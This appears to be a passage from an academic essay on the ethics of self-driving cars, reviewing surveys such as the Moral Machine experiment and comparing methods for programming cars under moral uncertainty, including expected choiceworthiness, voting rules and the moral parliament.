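Later surveys have replicated the moral judgement more reliably than the buying pattern. In *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022) asked 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan to choose between cars that save the most people, save their occupants or save pedestrians. In both countries, the most popular program for all cars was also the most popular one to buy. In the UK, 55% thought that all cars should save the most people and 46% would choose that program for themselves, while only 23% wanted to buy the car that saves its occupants. In Japan, 55% favoured the pedestrian-saving program for all cars and 57%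 would buy it.

The gap reappeared when a relative was involved. When the UK respondents imagined that a young family member would often ride in the car, 57% chose the program that saves occupants. When they imagined the same relative often being a pedestrian, 50% chose to save pedestrians, compared with 74% in Japan. Chinese results are also mixed. Takaguchi and colleagues cite a survey of 580 people who would pay more for a car that saves its occupants. But Sui (2023), in *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, found that over half of 460 people were reluctant to buy a car that puts its owner first.

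Respondents again disliked having one setting imposed on every car. In the UK, 74% said they would probably buy a self-driving car, but only 47% would if every car had to save its occupants. In Japan, the share fell from 82% to 60% if every car had to save pedestrians. Takaguchi and colleagues took this as a reason to let buyers choose their own setting. However, respondents answered the general question before they read the descriptions of the programs, so some of the fall may come from reading about whom the car would kill.

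Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, thought the original result arose because the question put people in the passenger's seat. They gave 300 people an imaginary £50,000 to divide between a car that swerves, killing its passenger, and one that stays on course, killing ten pedestrians. People who imagined themselves as the passenger gave the car that swerves about £10,000 less than the other car. People told they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians gave it about £30,000 more. A second experiment with another 300 people gave similar results.

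This wording changes the choice as well as the point of view, though. In the table above, your own car affects only your risk as a passenger, because on foot you are in danger from other people's cars. Martin and colleagues had people imagine standing in front of the same car they were pricing, which makes the purchase more like choosing one program for every car. Their result suggests that people might support a common rule if they thought about it as both passengers and pedestrians, contrary to what the earlier surveys implied about regulation. The temptation to buy a protective car while everyone else's car swerves would remain.

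### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan also helped plan a much larger project, the Moral Machine website, which opened in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions that visitors from 233 countries and territories made there. According to the manuscript version, more than 2.3 million people took part.

Each session consisted of 13 accidents. For each one, a visitor saw two pictures, one for each thing the car could do, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one accident, the car's brakes have failed. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it.

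The accidents varied nine factors:

- whether the potential victims were humans or pets
- how many there were
- their age
- their gender
- their physical fitness
- their social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

One accident in each session was entirely random. The other twelve included two for each of the first six factors, and the software set the remaining three factors at random. There were about 26 million possible accidents, so hardly anyone saw the same one twice.

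A single answer reveals little about a person's reasons. Someone who spares the passengers in the example may be thinking of the boy, or may blame the pedestrians for ignoring the signal. To separate the factors, Awad and colleagues calculated the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age, it is

$$\text{AMCE}_{\text{age}}=\operatorname{E}_z\big[\Pr(\text{spare}\mid\text{young},z)-\Pr(\text{spare}\mid\text{old},z)\big]$$

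Here *z* stands for all the other factors, and E is the average over them. In an example with invented numbers, a young group always faces an old one and only legality varies.

| Who crosses legally | Visitors spare the young | Visitors spare the old | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The young group | 90% | 10% | 0.80 |
| The old group | 60% | 40% | 0.20 |

The AMCE for age is 0.50, the average of the two differences. Legality matters to these visitors, but it helps the young as often as the old, so its effect cancels out.

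The figure for age was 0.49, which is the difference between how often visitors spared the young and the old, not the share of people who favour the young. Since visitors had to spare one group or the other, they spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the old about 25.5%. Only the preferences for humans over pets and for more lives over fewer were comparably strong. Visitors had weaker preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. Among the 492,921 people who filled in an optional questionnaire, Awad and colleagues found no group by age, education, gender, income, politics or religion whose preferences were reversed.

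An AMCE gives the direction and strength of an average preference. It doesn't show whether people want a car to use the factor at all, because very different populations can produce the same number. Suppose half the visitors always spare the young, and the other half toss a coin because they think age is irrelevant. The young survive 75% of the time, so the AMCE is 0.50. It is also 0.50 if three quarters of visitors always spare the young and a quarter always spare the old. And it is 0.50 if every visitor would like cars to ignore age but, when forced to choose, spares the young group three times out of four. A policymaker should treat these populations very differently, but can't distinguish them using the published average.

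### Three clusters of countries

Awad and colleagues also calculated the nine effects separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents. They put each effect on a common scale and used an algorithm to group the countries with the most similar profiles, which produced three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence.

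The clusters differ mostly in how strong the preferences are. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the East and stronger in the South, and Southern respondents had a weaker preference than the others for sparing humans over pets. The weak preference for pedestrians over passengers was about the same in all three clusters, so the clusters alone don't explain why Takaguchi and colleagues' Japanese respondents favored saving pedestrians so much more than the British respondents did.

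Some of the differences between countries correlate with features of their societies. Respondents in countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally, and those in more unequal countries were more inclined to spare people of high status. Awad and colleagues see such correlations as a sign that the data are reliable, and the correlations do suggest that the differences aren't just noise. But if young internet users dominate the sample in every country, each score could be wrong for that country's general population even if the countries are ranked correctly.

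The size of the sample doesn't correct this, because more answers from the same kinds of people reduce only random error. Random error is also considerable for some countries. If each of the 101 people in the smallest country sample completed one session, they made 202 choices about age, and chance alone could move their country's age score by about 0.12 in either direction.

Country scores are also easy to misread. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) tests robots using scores from the Moral Machine's website, which include 0.68 for the United States and 0.00 for Japan on sparing the larger group. The website rescales each preference so that the country where it is weakest gets 0 and the country where it is strongest gets 1. Japan's 0.00 means that its preference was the weakest of the 117 countries ranked, but most Japanese respondents may still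 have chosen to spare the larger group.

### What happens when people can choose equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested whether people wanted cars to use factors such as gender at all. They surveyed 2,352 people in the US and the UK, in samples that roughly matched each country's population. Half had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other half could also answer that cars should treat men and women equally.

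The people who had to choose gave similar answers to the Moral Machine's visitors, with 87.7% saving women. When equal treatment was available, 97.9% chose it. According to Takaguchi and colleagues, it was the most common answer to every question except the one about numbers, where about 40% still chose it. In a later study, 993 people chose between two cars. One car's decisions depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people were in danger and whether the car had to act. The other's also depended on personal features such as age and gender. Most people, 89.9%, chose the first car.

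Bigman and Gray used an analogy to explain how both sets of answers could be sincere. If a website forced people to choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might show a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want to share the road with cars that act on that bias.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected to the wording of the options. In the first two, the car would "kill" one group to save the other, while in the third it would simply treat their lives equally. An equally accurate third option would have been that the car should kill children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had partly dealt with this in a study of 843 people, where the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. In that study,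 92.6% still wanted the car to ignore gender and 84.7% wanted it to ignore status. But Awad and colleagues pointed out that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions.

They also published new data. After a session, visitors to the Moral Machine could adjust nine sliders to show how much each factor should matter. The slider for age had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and leaving it in the middle meant treating them equally. 585,531 people moved at least one slider. The table compares the three methods.

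| Factor | Moral Machine choices | Bigman and Gray, equal treatment allowed | Moral Machine sliders |
|---|---|---|---|
| More lives or fewer | Strongly for more | Most common answer: save more | For more |
| Young or old | Strongly for the young | About 80% for equal treatment | For the young |
| Crossing legally or not | Moderately for the law-abiding | Equal treatment first; with the new wording, 53.1% for the law-abiding | For the law-abiding |
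| Women or men | Weakly for women | 97.9% for equal treatment; 92.6% with the new wording | Most common position: equal |
| High or low status | For high status | 84.7% for ignoring status, with the new wording | Most common position: equal |

In both methods that let people refuse to choose by gender or status, most would refuse. Awad and colleagues accepted this for status, and suggested that the original choices reflected a bias that people wouldn't want a car to act on. In all three methods, people favour saving more lives.

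These surveys don't settle whether the public wants self-driving cars to favor the young. The sliders may exaggerate that preference because the software set their starting positions from each visitor's earlier choices. Someone who had just saved several children had to drag the slider back to the middle to express equality. Awad and colleagues therefore also looked only at people who had moved the age slider, and still found a preference for the young, but people who adjust a suggested answer often don't move far enough from it. Bigman and Gray's wording, on the other hand, may have pushed people away from favoring the young. A fair test would ask a representative sample about age and describe all three options equally bluntly.

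### Do more realistic dilemmas change the answers?

Later experiments changed the dilemmas. In an online experiment in November 2021, researchers showed 406 people eight drawings, more realistic than those in earlier studies, in which a car could continue towards pedestrians or swerve and put its passengers at risk. Respondents could also state no preference, and about half had only 15 seconds to answer. They chose to swerve in 62.5% of cases and to continue in 18.6%, and stated no preference in 18.9%. Those with the time limit were more likely to choose swerving. Swerving was the most common answer in every type of scenario, and people chose it more often when the pedestrians outnumbered the passengers or the car had a red light.

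The "no preference" answers are hard to interpret, since some people may have wanted every life to count equally and others may have been unable to decide. The time limit makes the task more like an emergency for a human driver. But the people who set a car's policy have months to think, so it isn't obvious that hurried answers are the better guide for them.

The point of view people take also affects their choices, but the effect is limited. Frank and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, collected over 12,000 decisions in the US and Denmark on dilemmas modelled on the Moral Machine. According to the summary by Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people who took the passenger's view were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian than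 people who took the pedestrian's view, but most of those who took the passenger's view would still have sacrificed the passenger. There was no clear effect of viewpoint in the 2021 experiment, which used static drawings.

All of these are judgements about what a car should do, which Kallioinen and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, distinguish from moral actions, or what people actually do. Virtual reality gets closer to actions, because participants see the people ahead and have to respond. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, found that participants were surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves to save others, took the victims' ages into account, and would swerve onto a pavement if this saved more lives. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described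 by Utilitarianism* (2017), another virtual driving study, found that participants' choices mostly fitted a rule of saving the most people.

Takaguchi and colleagues list five studies that used virtual reality or a driving simulator, and in each the dominant choice was to save the larger group. Two of the five each report 189 participants in Germany, so they may not be independent. In the simulator study, which had 40 participants, people were more willing to take the danger on themselves when their own chance of survival was higher, an effect that can't be measured in surveys that present outcomes as certain.

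These virtual-reality studies make it unlikely that the preference for saving more people is just a product of the Moral Machine's cartoon pictures. They are weaker evidence about self-sacrifice, because participants who steer into a virtual wall are in no more danger than people ticking a box on a survey. The studies also can't settle the dispute about purchases, since participants aren't spending their own money on a car that might kill them.

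### Why the same person answers differently

In Takaguchi and colleagues' survey, changing one detail changed many people's choice of car. *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (Rhim and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory of why this happens. It divides a moral decision about a crash into four stages. A person first frames the situation by picking out what it is mainly about, then has a quick intuitive reaction, reasons more deliberately, and forms an intention about what the car should do.

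How much reasoning a case provokes depends on what the theory calls its perceived moral intensity, or how serious it seems to that person. Rhim and colleagues take the six components of this from the management scholar Thomas Jones:

- **Magnitude of consequences:** a death weighs more than a minor injury.
- **Social consensus:** people agree more about protecting pedestrians who obey the law than about protecting a driver who caused the crash.
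- **Probability of effect:** an unlikely injury seems less serious than a certain one.
- **Temporal immediacy:** harm within five years seems more pressing than the same harm within twenty.
- **Proximity:** harm to a relative matters more to people than harm to a stranger.
- **Concentration of effect:** ten deaths in one crash have more impact than five.

One of their cases shows how framing can affect a choice. A truck driver sees a small car change lanes and come straight at the truck. The truck driver can brake and turn, which kills the careless car driver but leaves the truck driver with a minor injury, or leave the road and hit a utility pole, which seriously injures only the truck driver. Someone who sees this mainly as a question of reducing harm will choose the pole, but someone who sees it as a question of whether they must suffer for another person's mistake may not. In earlier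 interviews by Rhim and colleagues, the value people emphasised determined which option they chose.

The theory fits several of the survey results. Placing a relative in the car or among the pedestrians increases the respondent's proximity to that group, and raising the number of pedestrians from one to ten increases the magnitude of the harm. On this view, a person who answers these cases differently may be applying several values whose importance depends on the case, as a moral pluralist would expect.

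A less flattering explanation is that people favour whoever they love and describe it as a moral view afterwards. Rhim and colleagues can't rule this out with their theory, because they say that people give more weight to those close to them without saying whether they should. The theory can also explain almost any change of mind in hindsight, since a new detail nearly always affects at least one of its six components. Rhim and colleagues propose these links but don't test them. To test them, researchers would have to ask people how serious each component seems before they choose, and then check whether those ratings predict when they change their minds.

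Under either explanation, policymakers can't easily rely on a single survey question, because the answer depends on which situation the question brings to mind. A parent may want cars to protect occupants when imagining driving a child to school, but to protect pedestrians when imagining the child walking home.

### From survey answers to a car's policy

The Moral Machine's results reliably show which of two groups its visitors spared when they had to spare exactly one. Awad and colleagues told policymakers not to treat the data as the final word, because the visitors chose to take part. They also acknowledged that the scenarios unrealistically assumed that the car knew everyone's age and exactly who would die. They warned in their manuscript that preferences might change once cars had killed real people, whose names and faces the public would know.

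Several recent papers reuse the 2018 material and add little new evidence about the public. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), for example, measures how far language models' judgements are from the nine human averages. LaCroix's objection to moral benchmarks would apply to anyone who took a close match as a sign of good judgement. Other researchers have changed the format. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), which studies groups discussing a car dilemma, includes a rule that treats all lives equally, in response to criticism of forced choices.

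Surveys that offer a third option still leave out some views. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) ran two experiments with 523 participants in total, who preferred to leave decisions in these dilemmas to a human driver rather than an AI. Moral Machine participants could not express this preference because they could only choose what the car should do.

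The surveys are most useful for ruling policies out. Favouring high-status pedestrians found no support in any method that let people reject the idea. The claim that people prefer saving more lives is fairly robust, although a sizeable minority chose equal treatment when they could. The evidence on favouring children is mixed, since the Moral Machine results support it but Bigman and Gray's can be cited against it. Awad and colleagues noted that German guidelines forbid distinctions by age, and predicted a backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child. That prediction is about public acceptance, and it gives a government a reason to explain its rule. Turning conflicting answers into one policy would also take a voting rule or some other procedure, which the survey averages don't provide.

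Surveys don't supply the missing weight *k* either. In Bonnefon and colleagues' second survey, people began to strongly favour sacrificing the passenger once the car could save five or more pedestrians. But the passenger chose to ride in the car and benefits from the trip, unlike the skidding motorcyclist. People who would sacrifice a passenger to save five pedestrians may want a car to save many more before it kills someone outside it, and the survey didn't ask them about that. The result therefore doesn't show that most people's *k* is below 5.

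## How should a car be programmed when it is uncertain which moral theory is right?

A design team that can't settle on a value for *k* may have a deeper doubt about whether causing a death is worse than allowing one. Vikram Bhargava and Tae Wan Kim brought this kind of doubt into the debate with *Autonomous Vehicles and Moral Uncertainty* (2017), the opening chapter of the collection *Robot Ethics 2.0*. The team can't wait for philosophers to agree, because any car it releases will treat the two kinds of death either equally or differently, so it needs a method for choosing while it is still unsure.

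MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a method that uses two quantities:

- **Credence** in a theory, *C(Tᵢ)*, is the decision-maker's degree of belief that theory *i* is right.
- **Choiceworthiness**, *CWᵢ(A)*, is the strength of the reasons for choosing option *A* if theory *i* is right.

The method works like expected utility, with moral theories in place of possible worlds, and the option with the highest total is the one to choose:

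$$EC(A)=\sum_{i=1}^{n} C(T_i)\,CW_i(A)$$

This total is the option's expected choiceworthiness.

### A crash scored by two theories

Suppose a car can't stop in time to avoid five pedestrians in its lane. If it stays, it kills all five, and if it swerves, it kills one person standing beside the lane. The team has a credence of 0.6 in a theory that counts only deaths, and 0.4 in a theory that forbids redirecting harm onto someone who was safe.

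| Option | Counts deaths (0.6) | Forbids redirecting harm (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −5 | 0 | −3 |
| Swerve | −1 | −10 | −4.6 |

The car stays, even though the team thinks it more likely than not that the car should swerve. With these values, the car would swerve only if the team's credence in counting deaths were more than about 71%. But if the team changes the −10 to −5 and keeps its original credences, swerving scores −2.6 and wins. Changing the −10 to −6 instead makes the two options tie.

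These totals also imply a value for *k*. Each death the car allows lowers the total by 0.6, and the death it causes lowers it by 4.6, so *k* is about 7.7. If the table used −5 instead of −10, *k* would be about 4.3. The method can therefore supply the missing weight, but only after someone has chosen between −10 and −5.

MacAskill and colleagues support the method partly with cases where hedging seems wise. In one, Susan can give a drug to a human, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them, and she is evenly divided on whether a chimpanzee's welfare matters. Giving all of it to one patient would be extremely wrong on one of the two views, while splitting it would be slightly wrong on both. Susan should probably split it, even though she is certain that this isn't the best option on either view. She would never split it if she simply acted on the view she thought most likely.

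MacAskill and colleagues also argue that it would be arbitrary to treat moral uncertainty differently from other kinds. They say we can assign a probability to a moral theory even though it is either true or false, just as we can to a claim about the thousandth digit of π. Someone who hasn't worked out that digit should pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is 7. People may also not know which kind of uncertainty they have. An engineer who wonders whether a close pass wrongs a cyclist may be unsure how frightening it is or how much fright matters, and it would be odd if the room the car should leave depended on which of these it was.

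A car faces moral and factual uncertainty at once. If the swerve had only a 50% chance of killing the person beside the lane, it would score −0.5 under the theory that counts deaths. If the other theory's −10 also halves, swerving has the better overall score, at −2.3 against −3 for staying in the lane. But the other theory might hold that deliberately endangering a bystander is just as wrong if the bystander survives. Its score for swerving would then remain −10, and the car would stay in its lane.

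### Putting the theories on one scale

The theory that forbids redirecting harm only ranks staying above swerving, so −5 or −1,000 would express it as well as the team's −10. A more detailed theory might add that swerving into two people is twice as bad as swerving into one, which fixes the ratios between its own scores. But multiplying all of those scores by 100 would leave the theory's recommendations unchanged while giving it a hundred times more influence in the sum. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) compares this to adding one theory's scores in "utils" to another's in "micro-utils".

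Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates the difficulty with a version of the footbridge case. Utilitarianism requires pushing one person to save five, while Kantianism forbids it because it uses that person merely as a means. To calculate expected choiceworthiness, we have to know whether letting the five die is as bad under utilitarianism as killing the one is under Kantianism, and neither theory contains the answer.

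The team could choose an act that is wrong under both theories, such as running someone over for no reason, and give it the same score in both. That score is −1 under the theory that counts deaths. If redirecting harm is no worse than running someone over for no reason under the other theory, swerving scores −1 overall and easily beats staying. If it is ten times worse, the −10 comes back, but that seems a strange thing to believe. The prohibition therefore has little chance of deciding the case on this scale. A defender of the prohibition could fairly object to the scale, since an act may be wrong under both theories but its wrongness may matter more under one.

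MacAskill and colleagues think that comparisons between theories are often meaningful, and they propose other methods for when they aren't. If the theories give scores on unrelated scales, the decision-maker can use variance voting, which rescales the scores so that each theory's vary equally across the options. If the theories only rank the options, the decision-maker can use a voting rule. Both methods remove the need to choose between −10 and −5, but they also discard any real difference in how much is at stake under each theory.

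### Other methods on the same crash

The simplest alternative is to follow the theory with the highest credence. The car then swerves, whatever number the team assigns to the wrongness of redirecting harm. One problem is that the result depends on how finely the team divides up its theories. Suppose the team notices that its first theory has two versions, one counting deaths and the other counting lost years of life, and gives each a credence of 0.3. Under both versions, the car should swerve. But the theory against redirecting harm, at 0.4, now has the highest credence, so the car does not swerve.

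Choosing the option most likely to be permissible avoids this problem, because the two versions together still give swerving a 0.6 probability of being permissible. But this rule also ignores stakes, so the car would accept a 49% chance of a grave wrong to avoid a 51% chance of a trivial one.

A third option makes the remaining methods easier to tell apart. Suppose the car can also scrape along a barrier on the other side of the lane. This slows it enough that only two of the five pedestrians die, but it injures the passenger. This option scores −2 on the theory that counts deaths, and −1 on the theory against redirecting harm because the passenger would otherwise have been safe. The option's expected choiceworthiness is −1.6, the best of the three.

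Borda voting gives an option points for every other option it beats, weighted by the credence in the theories that rank it higher. The theory with credence 0.6 ranks swerving above both other options, so swerving gets 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points. Scraping the barrier gets 1.0 and staying gets 0.8, so the car swerves.

Now suppose the planner's options also include reaching the barrier slightly later, which kills three pedestrians and injures the passenger more seriously. Both theories rank this below the earlier scrape and above their own worst option. Nobody would choose it, but adding it changes the scores to 2.0 for the earlier scrape, 1.8 for swerving, 1.2 for staying and 1.0 for the late scrape, so the car now scrapes the barrier early. This is a serious defect for driving because a planner may compare many nearly identical paths, and the winner shouldn't depend on how many the software happens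 to generate.

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) proposes imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote, believing that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. In this case, 60 delegates favor counting deaths and 40 oppose redirecting harm. If they can't agree, they expect a 60% chance of swerving and a 40% chance of staying. That lottery is worth −2.6 to the delegates who count deaths and −6 to the others. Scraping the barrier is worth −2 and −1, so both groups do better by agreeing on it. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates have to believe in the lottery because the 60 would otherwise have no reason to bargain.

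The table shows what each method recommends.

| Method | Stay or swerve | With the barrier as a third option |
|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | Stay | Scrape the barrier |
| Likeliest theory | Swerve | Swerve |
| Option most likely to be permissible | Swerve | Swerve |
| Borda voting | Swerve | Swerve |
| Variance voting | Swerve | Scrape the barrier |
| Moral parliament | Swerve | Scrape the barrier |

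Changing −10 to −5 alters only the first "stay" result. With just two options, variance voting always selects the one ranked higher by the more probable theory, because rescaling makes the difference between the options the same size under both theories.

Newberry and Ord think the parliament is also better at finding compromises. They argue that maximizing expected choiceworthiness tends to select an option that is excellent on one theory and barely conscionable on the other. Suppose two theories have equal credence, each extreme option scores 10 on one theory and 0 on the other, and a compromise scores 4 on both. Each extreme then has an expected choiceworthiness of 5, compared with 4 for the compromise. But delegates who care only about their own average score would also reject the compromise, since an even lottery between the extremes is worth 5 to each side. The parliament would choose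 the compromise only if the delegates disliked risk, which is an extra assumption.

Methods that avoid comparing stakes have a further problem when decisions come in a series. Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* that following the most likely theory can lead to choices that, taken together, are worse than the opposite choices according to every theory under consideration. He extends the argument to Borda and variance voting. The same thing can happen to a team that picks whatever is most likely to be permissible. Suppose the team has equal credence in three theories and considers three driving rules, one at a time. Each rule scores +1 on two theories and −10 on the third, which is a different theory for each rule. The team adopts all three rules because each is two-thirds likely to be permissible. Together the rules score −8 on every theory, whereas adopting none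 of them would have scored 0.

A design team can judge rules as a package more easily than a driver can, because it sets many of them in advance. In a moral parliament, delegates representing different moral theories could then trade votes on one rule for votes on another. But Newberry and Ord warn that the decision becomes too complex to work out if the package covers everything.

### Extreme theories, credences and doubts about the method

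Expected choiceworthiness can let a very unlikely theory dominate a car's decisions. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any animal, even the smallest insect by accident, is as bad as killing a human. Suppose a team gives this theory a credence of one in a thousand. A car expected to hit a thousand insects over a summer would have to count them as one human death. Fatal crashes are so rare that avoiding insects would soon determine how fast the car drives, or whether it drives at all. A theory with an infinite penalty would dominate the car's decisions at any credence above zero.

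One reply is to use a method that limits each theory's influence. In a parliament of a thousand, the insect theory has one delegate, however bad the deaths are according to that theory. However, Newberry and Ord cite a result by the philosopher Nick Beckstead about empirical uncertainty, which is that every approach is reckless about tiny chances of enormous stakes, too timid about them, or inconsistent across choices. The parliament is inconsistent. If three theories with equal credence rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A team could instead keep expected choiceworthiness and cap the penalties, but it would need a moral argument for the cap.

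Another objection concerns where the credences come from. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest using the system designer's beliefs or a survey of the people affected, but a survey can give very different numbers from any individual's credences. If 60% of people are certain that the car should swerve and 40% are certain that it should stay, the survey gives credences of 0.6 and 0.4, although nobody is uncertain. If everyone leans 60–40 towards swerving and has to pick one answer, it gives 1 and 0. The first survey measures moral disagreement, and a team that treats its results as credences is assuming that a theory is more likely to be true if more people believe it.

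MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether the right credences are the ones people have or the ones they ought to have given the evidence. They don't think the credences need to be precise. In the original example, the car stays whenever the credence in counting deaths is below 71%, so two engineers with credences of 50% and 65% can agree on what it should do. A team can check whether a decision stays the same across the range of credences its members find reasonable. But the threshold depends on the scale. With −5 instead of −10, it falls to about 56%, and the two engineers disagree.

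A team may also be unsure which method to use. If half its members favour expected choiceworthiness and the others favour following the most likely theory, they may again disagree about what the car should do in a crash, and they could have the same doubts about any method for choosing between methods. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can't be uncertain at infinitely many levels, because they soon lose track of what the question means. They suggest going up to the first level at which you have no doubts and following the rule you find there. This stops the regress for one person but helps less with a team whose members stop at different levels.

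*There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness* (2023) argues, more radically, that expected choiceworthiness is undefined on minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, and that every theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty produces pathological results. A team that has listed two theories and scored three options can still do the sum, but it can't assume that the result approximates some correct total over all possible moral theories.

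Harman thinks moral uncertainty is irrelevant to what a person ought to do. On this view, a team that programs the wrong behaviour has acted wrongly even if that behaviour looked best given how likely it thought each moral theory was. False moral beliefs are no excuse, because holding them involves caring too little about what makes the act wrong. MacAskill and colleagues answer that we can't reasonably blame someone who carefully examines the evidence and arguments and then avoids the gravest possible wrong. Harman may still be right that the family of a pedestrian hit by the car has a complaint. But a team that doesn't know which theory is right can't follow the instruction to do what is actually right.

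### Four attempts to use these ideas in software

Ecoffet and Lehman treated moral uncertainty as a problem in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If the moral theories' values for an action can be put on a common scale, the reward is the sum of those values, each weighted by the credence given to its theory. For theories without a common scale, they tested two voting methods in small grid worlds based on trolley problems, with no driving involved.

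In a method called Nash voting, a separate learner represents each theory and spends a fixed budget of votes on the actions that theory favours. With only one trolley problem to solve, both learners always spent their whole budget, so the theory with the higher credence won no matter how many people were on the track. When there were two problems in a row, the learners began to save votes for the one with higher stakes.

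Ecoffet and Lehman's variance voting measured how much each theory's scores varied across all the situations the agent met, which made it sensitive to stakes even in a single trolley problem. It also produced compromises. In one test the agent could do nothing, push a large man onto the track, or divert the trolley towards two people. Diverting the trolley was neither theory's first choice. Nash voting almost never chose it, but variance voting often did when the credences were close. Variance voting failed when Ecoffet and Lehman added an action that would harm a huge number of people. The agent never took that action, but in many cases having it available made the agent do nothing instead of diverting the trolley.

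Their most useful result for cars may be that a designer could change an agent's credences without retraining it, because they trained the agents across a wide range of credences. A manufacturer that revised its moral views could then, in principle, update its cars' behaviour by changing a few numbers.

*Computer Says I Don't Know* (Martinho, Kroesen and Chorus, 2021) estimates the credences from data on people's choices. It uses a latent class choice model, which estimates how many groups with similar preferences would best explain those choices, how large each group is, and how much its members value each option. Each group's size serves as the credence in its moral outlook. Unlike a vote on each decision, this method uses a few groups to represent everybody, so the software can calculate quickly. The paper's example, as TU Delft explains, is an AI making transport policy. In some cases,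 a morally uncertain system chose a different policy from one that used a single set of preferences.

The model puts every group's values in the same units, but it derives those units from how consistently people choose, so it may not solve the problem of scale. Suppose 60% of people belong to a group that picks swerving nine times out of ten, and 40% to a group that picks staying 99 times out of 100. In a standard model of this kind, the gap between the two options is the logarithm of the odds, about 2.2 for the first group and 4.6 for the second. Weighted by group size, staying wins by 1.84 to 1.32. The smaller group may care more strongly, or it may just have read the questions more carefully, and we can't tell which from the estimate.

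Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, came closest to the case of self-driving cars by applying Borda voting to the Moral Machine. They took the 51,122 respondents who had answered all 13 dilemmas and counted how often each one's choices fitted six principles: three forms of utilitarianism and three of deontology, which judges acts by duties and rights. The average counts determined how many of the 100 delegates in a moral parliament each principle received. The delegates then voted on the dilemmas by simple majority, by Borda voting or by letting the largest group decide.

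Borda voting seemed to respect more principles on average. Its advantage over a simple majority came only from letting delegates abstain, because every dilemma had two options. The results varied by about one principle out of six from case to case. Kuilman and colleagues thought it would be misleading to discuss whether the difference was significant, and they concluded that the outcome depends heavily on how researchers formulate the principles.

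In Kuilman and colleagues' version of hedonistic utilitarianism, the choice of whom to save can depend on the assumed life expectancy. The car saves whichever group has more years left to live, assuming that children are 10, elderly people are 60 and everyone lives to 85. One child and three elderly people then tie, at 75 years each. With a life expectancy of 90 the car should save the three elderly people, and with 80 it should save the child. Half of the principles were forms of utilitarianism, so a respondent who always saved more people could add delegates to several of them at once. Kuilman and colleagues left out virtue ethics, which judges acts by the character they express, because they found it too hard to formalise.

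More recent work that involves more than one moral theory doesn't always address uncertainty between them. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe a component that takes over when braking can't prevent a collision and decides whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. They trained it separately under a utilitarian framework and a Kantian one, and it runs under only one at a time. The weights in its reward formula balance safety rules, human feedback and an optional ethical penalty, and none of them is a credence in a theory.

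Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that the Kantian version also involves no moral reasoning, because the correct answer in all 200 scenarios was to stay on course. The optional Kantian penalty differs from this answer key because it applies only when a swerve hits somebody. A swerve onto an empty road would therefore be marked wrong but not penalized.

The utilitarian version learned from two student raters, who compared pairs of outcomes and said which was more ethical. It chose the action with the fewest casualties in only 42.5% of test scenarios. When Mbrice and colleagues removed the human feedback, accuracy peaked at 90.3%. They think the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm, and that the software accurately learned this preference. That may be part of the explanation, but the software never swerved left, which was the correct choice in half of the 200 scenarios,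 while it did swerve right. A dislike of redirecting harm should discourage swerving in either direction. The result could easily reflect a fault in training or, with only two raters, their individual quirks.

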